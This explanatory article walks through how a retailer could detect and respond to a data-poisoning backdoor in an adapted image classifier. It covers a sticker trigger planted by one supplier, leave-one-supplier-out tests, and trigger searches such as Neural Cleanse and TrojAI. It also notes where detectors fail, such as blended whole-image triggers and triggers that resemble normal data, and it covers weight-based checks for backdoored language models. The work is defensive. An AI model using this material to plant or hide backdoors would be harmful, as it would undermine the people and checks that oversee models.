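| Backdoor Invalidator | A small clean labeled set |
| DEFUSE | Public images and models, plus 10,000 clean images when poison is rare |
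| Hu and Duan's comparison of updates | Labeled data for each update, three saved models |

### Why good accuracy is no evidence of safety

None of these safeguards is reliable enough for the retailer to skip testing the finished model, and the most natural test says nothing about backdoors. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model contains one, and then measures a clean accuracy of 82%. The odds change as follows:

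$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(82\% \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(82\% \mid \text{no backdoor})}$$

A competent attacker preserves the model's accuracy on clean data, so the two probabilities are about equal and the chance is still 5%. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) also notes that many poisoning attacks don't change a model's validation performance.

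A larger test set doesn't make a backdoor easier to detect from overall accuracy. If one customer photo in 10,000 contains the sticker that triggers the backdoor, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the backdoor works every time.

### A small set of trusted photos

The retailer still needs to measure accuracy to find out whether adaptation was worthwhile. Its staff could photograph 20 products in each of the 65 categories, 1,300 photos in all, and label them. At 82% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. These photos must stay out of the adaptation run, and the retailer shouldn't use them to choose among twenty settings, because the best setting's score would overstate its accuracy.

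Twenty photos are too few to judge the model's accuracy on one category. If it gets 16 of 20 heaters right, its true accuracy on heaters could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The retailer should take about 300 photos of heaters, because a mistake in that category could be dangerous.

It should then compare the source and adapted models photo by photo. Suppose the source model recognizes 216 of the 300 heaters and the adapted model recognizes 243. Despite this clear improvement, the adapted model could still be mislabeling as kettles 12 heaters that the source model got right. A person should check what those 12 have in common. Adaptation on untampered data also produces errors that mostly go in one direction, so a cluster like this is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

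### Leaving out one supplier at a time

Records of origin allow a more informative comparison. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, bases a defense on such records. In a simple version, the retailer could adapt the source model four times, once on all the data and once without the data from each of its three suppliers. It would then paste a suspicious pattern from the audit, such as the yellow sticker, onto the 300 trusted heater photos. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

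| Model | Photos used | Accuracy on trusted photos | Stickered heaters classified as kettles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | None | 73% | 1% |
| Adapted on everything | 100,000 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the contractor | 40,000 | 79% | 1% |
| Without web photos | 70,000 | 81% | 31% |
| Without customer photos | 90,000 | 82% | 26% |

The effect disappears only when the contractor's photos are removed. Removing the web photos makes it stronger, because stickered kettles then make up almost half of all kettles. The source model serves as the control that Sheng and colleagues left out. If it had also classified 24% of the stickered heaters as kettles, the sticker would just be confusing the models.

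The retailer could not have detected the problem from accuracy alone, so it needs a pattern to test. If the audit found none, the retailer can cut patches from the contractor's kettle photos, paste them onto the trusted heater photos, and look for patches that make the full model answer "kettle" much more often than the model adapted without the contractor's photos. A patch showing a spout might push both models toward "kettle", but only the sticker should affect them so differently. This method can't find a pattern that covers the whole photo, and it fails if the contractor also uploaded stickered photos through customer accounts.

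A trusted dataset can also help in choosing among data suppliers. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) combines a small, clean reference set with data grouped by source, and its method learned successfully even when more than half of the data was corrupted or uninformative. A supplier whose corrupted data looks like clean data could still pass this comparison.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

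Software can also search for a trigger directly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes how Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used method, does this. For each category, it calculates the smallest change that makes the model put other images in that category. If 64 categories each need a change to about 900 pixels and "kettle" needs only 60, the model probably has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse works well against small patches but can miss triggers spread over the whole image, such as a cartoon blended into it.

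*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a newer search that needs only about 1,000 unlabeled images and could also reconstruct blended triggers in CLIP's image encoder. The search gave wrong verdicts in three tests on collections with very similar categories, including one on a clean model. Its developers recommend setting the alarm threshold with a few models known to be clean or poisoned, which the retailer could make from its own source model.

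The broadest evidence comes from a US government research program that tested detectors on many sets of models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger searches performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds. They needed a lot of computing, and worked less well when several triggers led to the same category or when the trigger looked like a normal part of the data, as a yellow price sticker could. A finding is therefore useful, but a search that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring. The retailer should run the same search on its source model, because any shortcut it finds there didn't come from the contractor.

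For language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes that training produced in a suspect model with those in clean models. The test flagged every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed those false alarms. The threshold for one of the three model families still depended on a single clean model, so the retailer would want to train several clean models of its own before relying on the test.

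### The retailer's decision

The results in the table rule out releasing the model adapted on all the data. The model adapted without the contractor's data is 6 points more accurate than the source model and isn't affected by the sticker, so the retailer should probably release that one. Before releasing it, the retailer has to check the remaining suppliers again, because removing the contractor's data raises the customers' share of the kettles from 10% to 25%. If this model had scored only 74%, the gain would have been within the margin of error, and keeping the source model would have been the better choice.

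The decision is harder if every test comes back clean. Including the contractor's photos then raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, or 30,000 fewer mistakes a year if the app handles a million photos. Most of those mistakes would only have made a customer take a second photo. But the contractor alone supplied 60% of the data and could profit from a backdoor that the tests missed. For product search, where nobody gains by passing off a heater as a kettle, the retailer can reasonably release the full model. For the recall check, it should use the model trained without the contractor's photos and have a person look at any product that either this model or the source model classifies as a heater.

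The release record for the recall check could then read: "The adapted model was about 6 points more accurate than the source model on 1,300 staff photos. Yellow stickers had no effect on its results for 300 heaters. We can't rule out other triggers in the web and customer photos, especially patterns that cover the whole image. The on-call engineer can restore the source model without further approval."

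To be able to roll back the new model, the retailer needs to store the source model, the exact dataset version and their hashes before release, where suppliers and ordinary staff can't change them. It also has to decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, for instance if the new model classifies two heaters as kettles and both have the same unusual mark. A fall in overall accuracy would be useless as a trigger.

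After a rollback, the retailer can use the misclassified photos to identify the supplier responsible, by combining the tracing technique in *Poison Forensics* (2021) with records of origin. It should then adapt the source model again without that supplier's photos. It must also recheck the products that the withdrawn model cleared, because restoring the old model doesn't recall a heater that has already passed the check.
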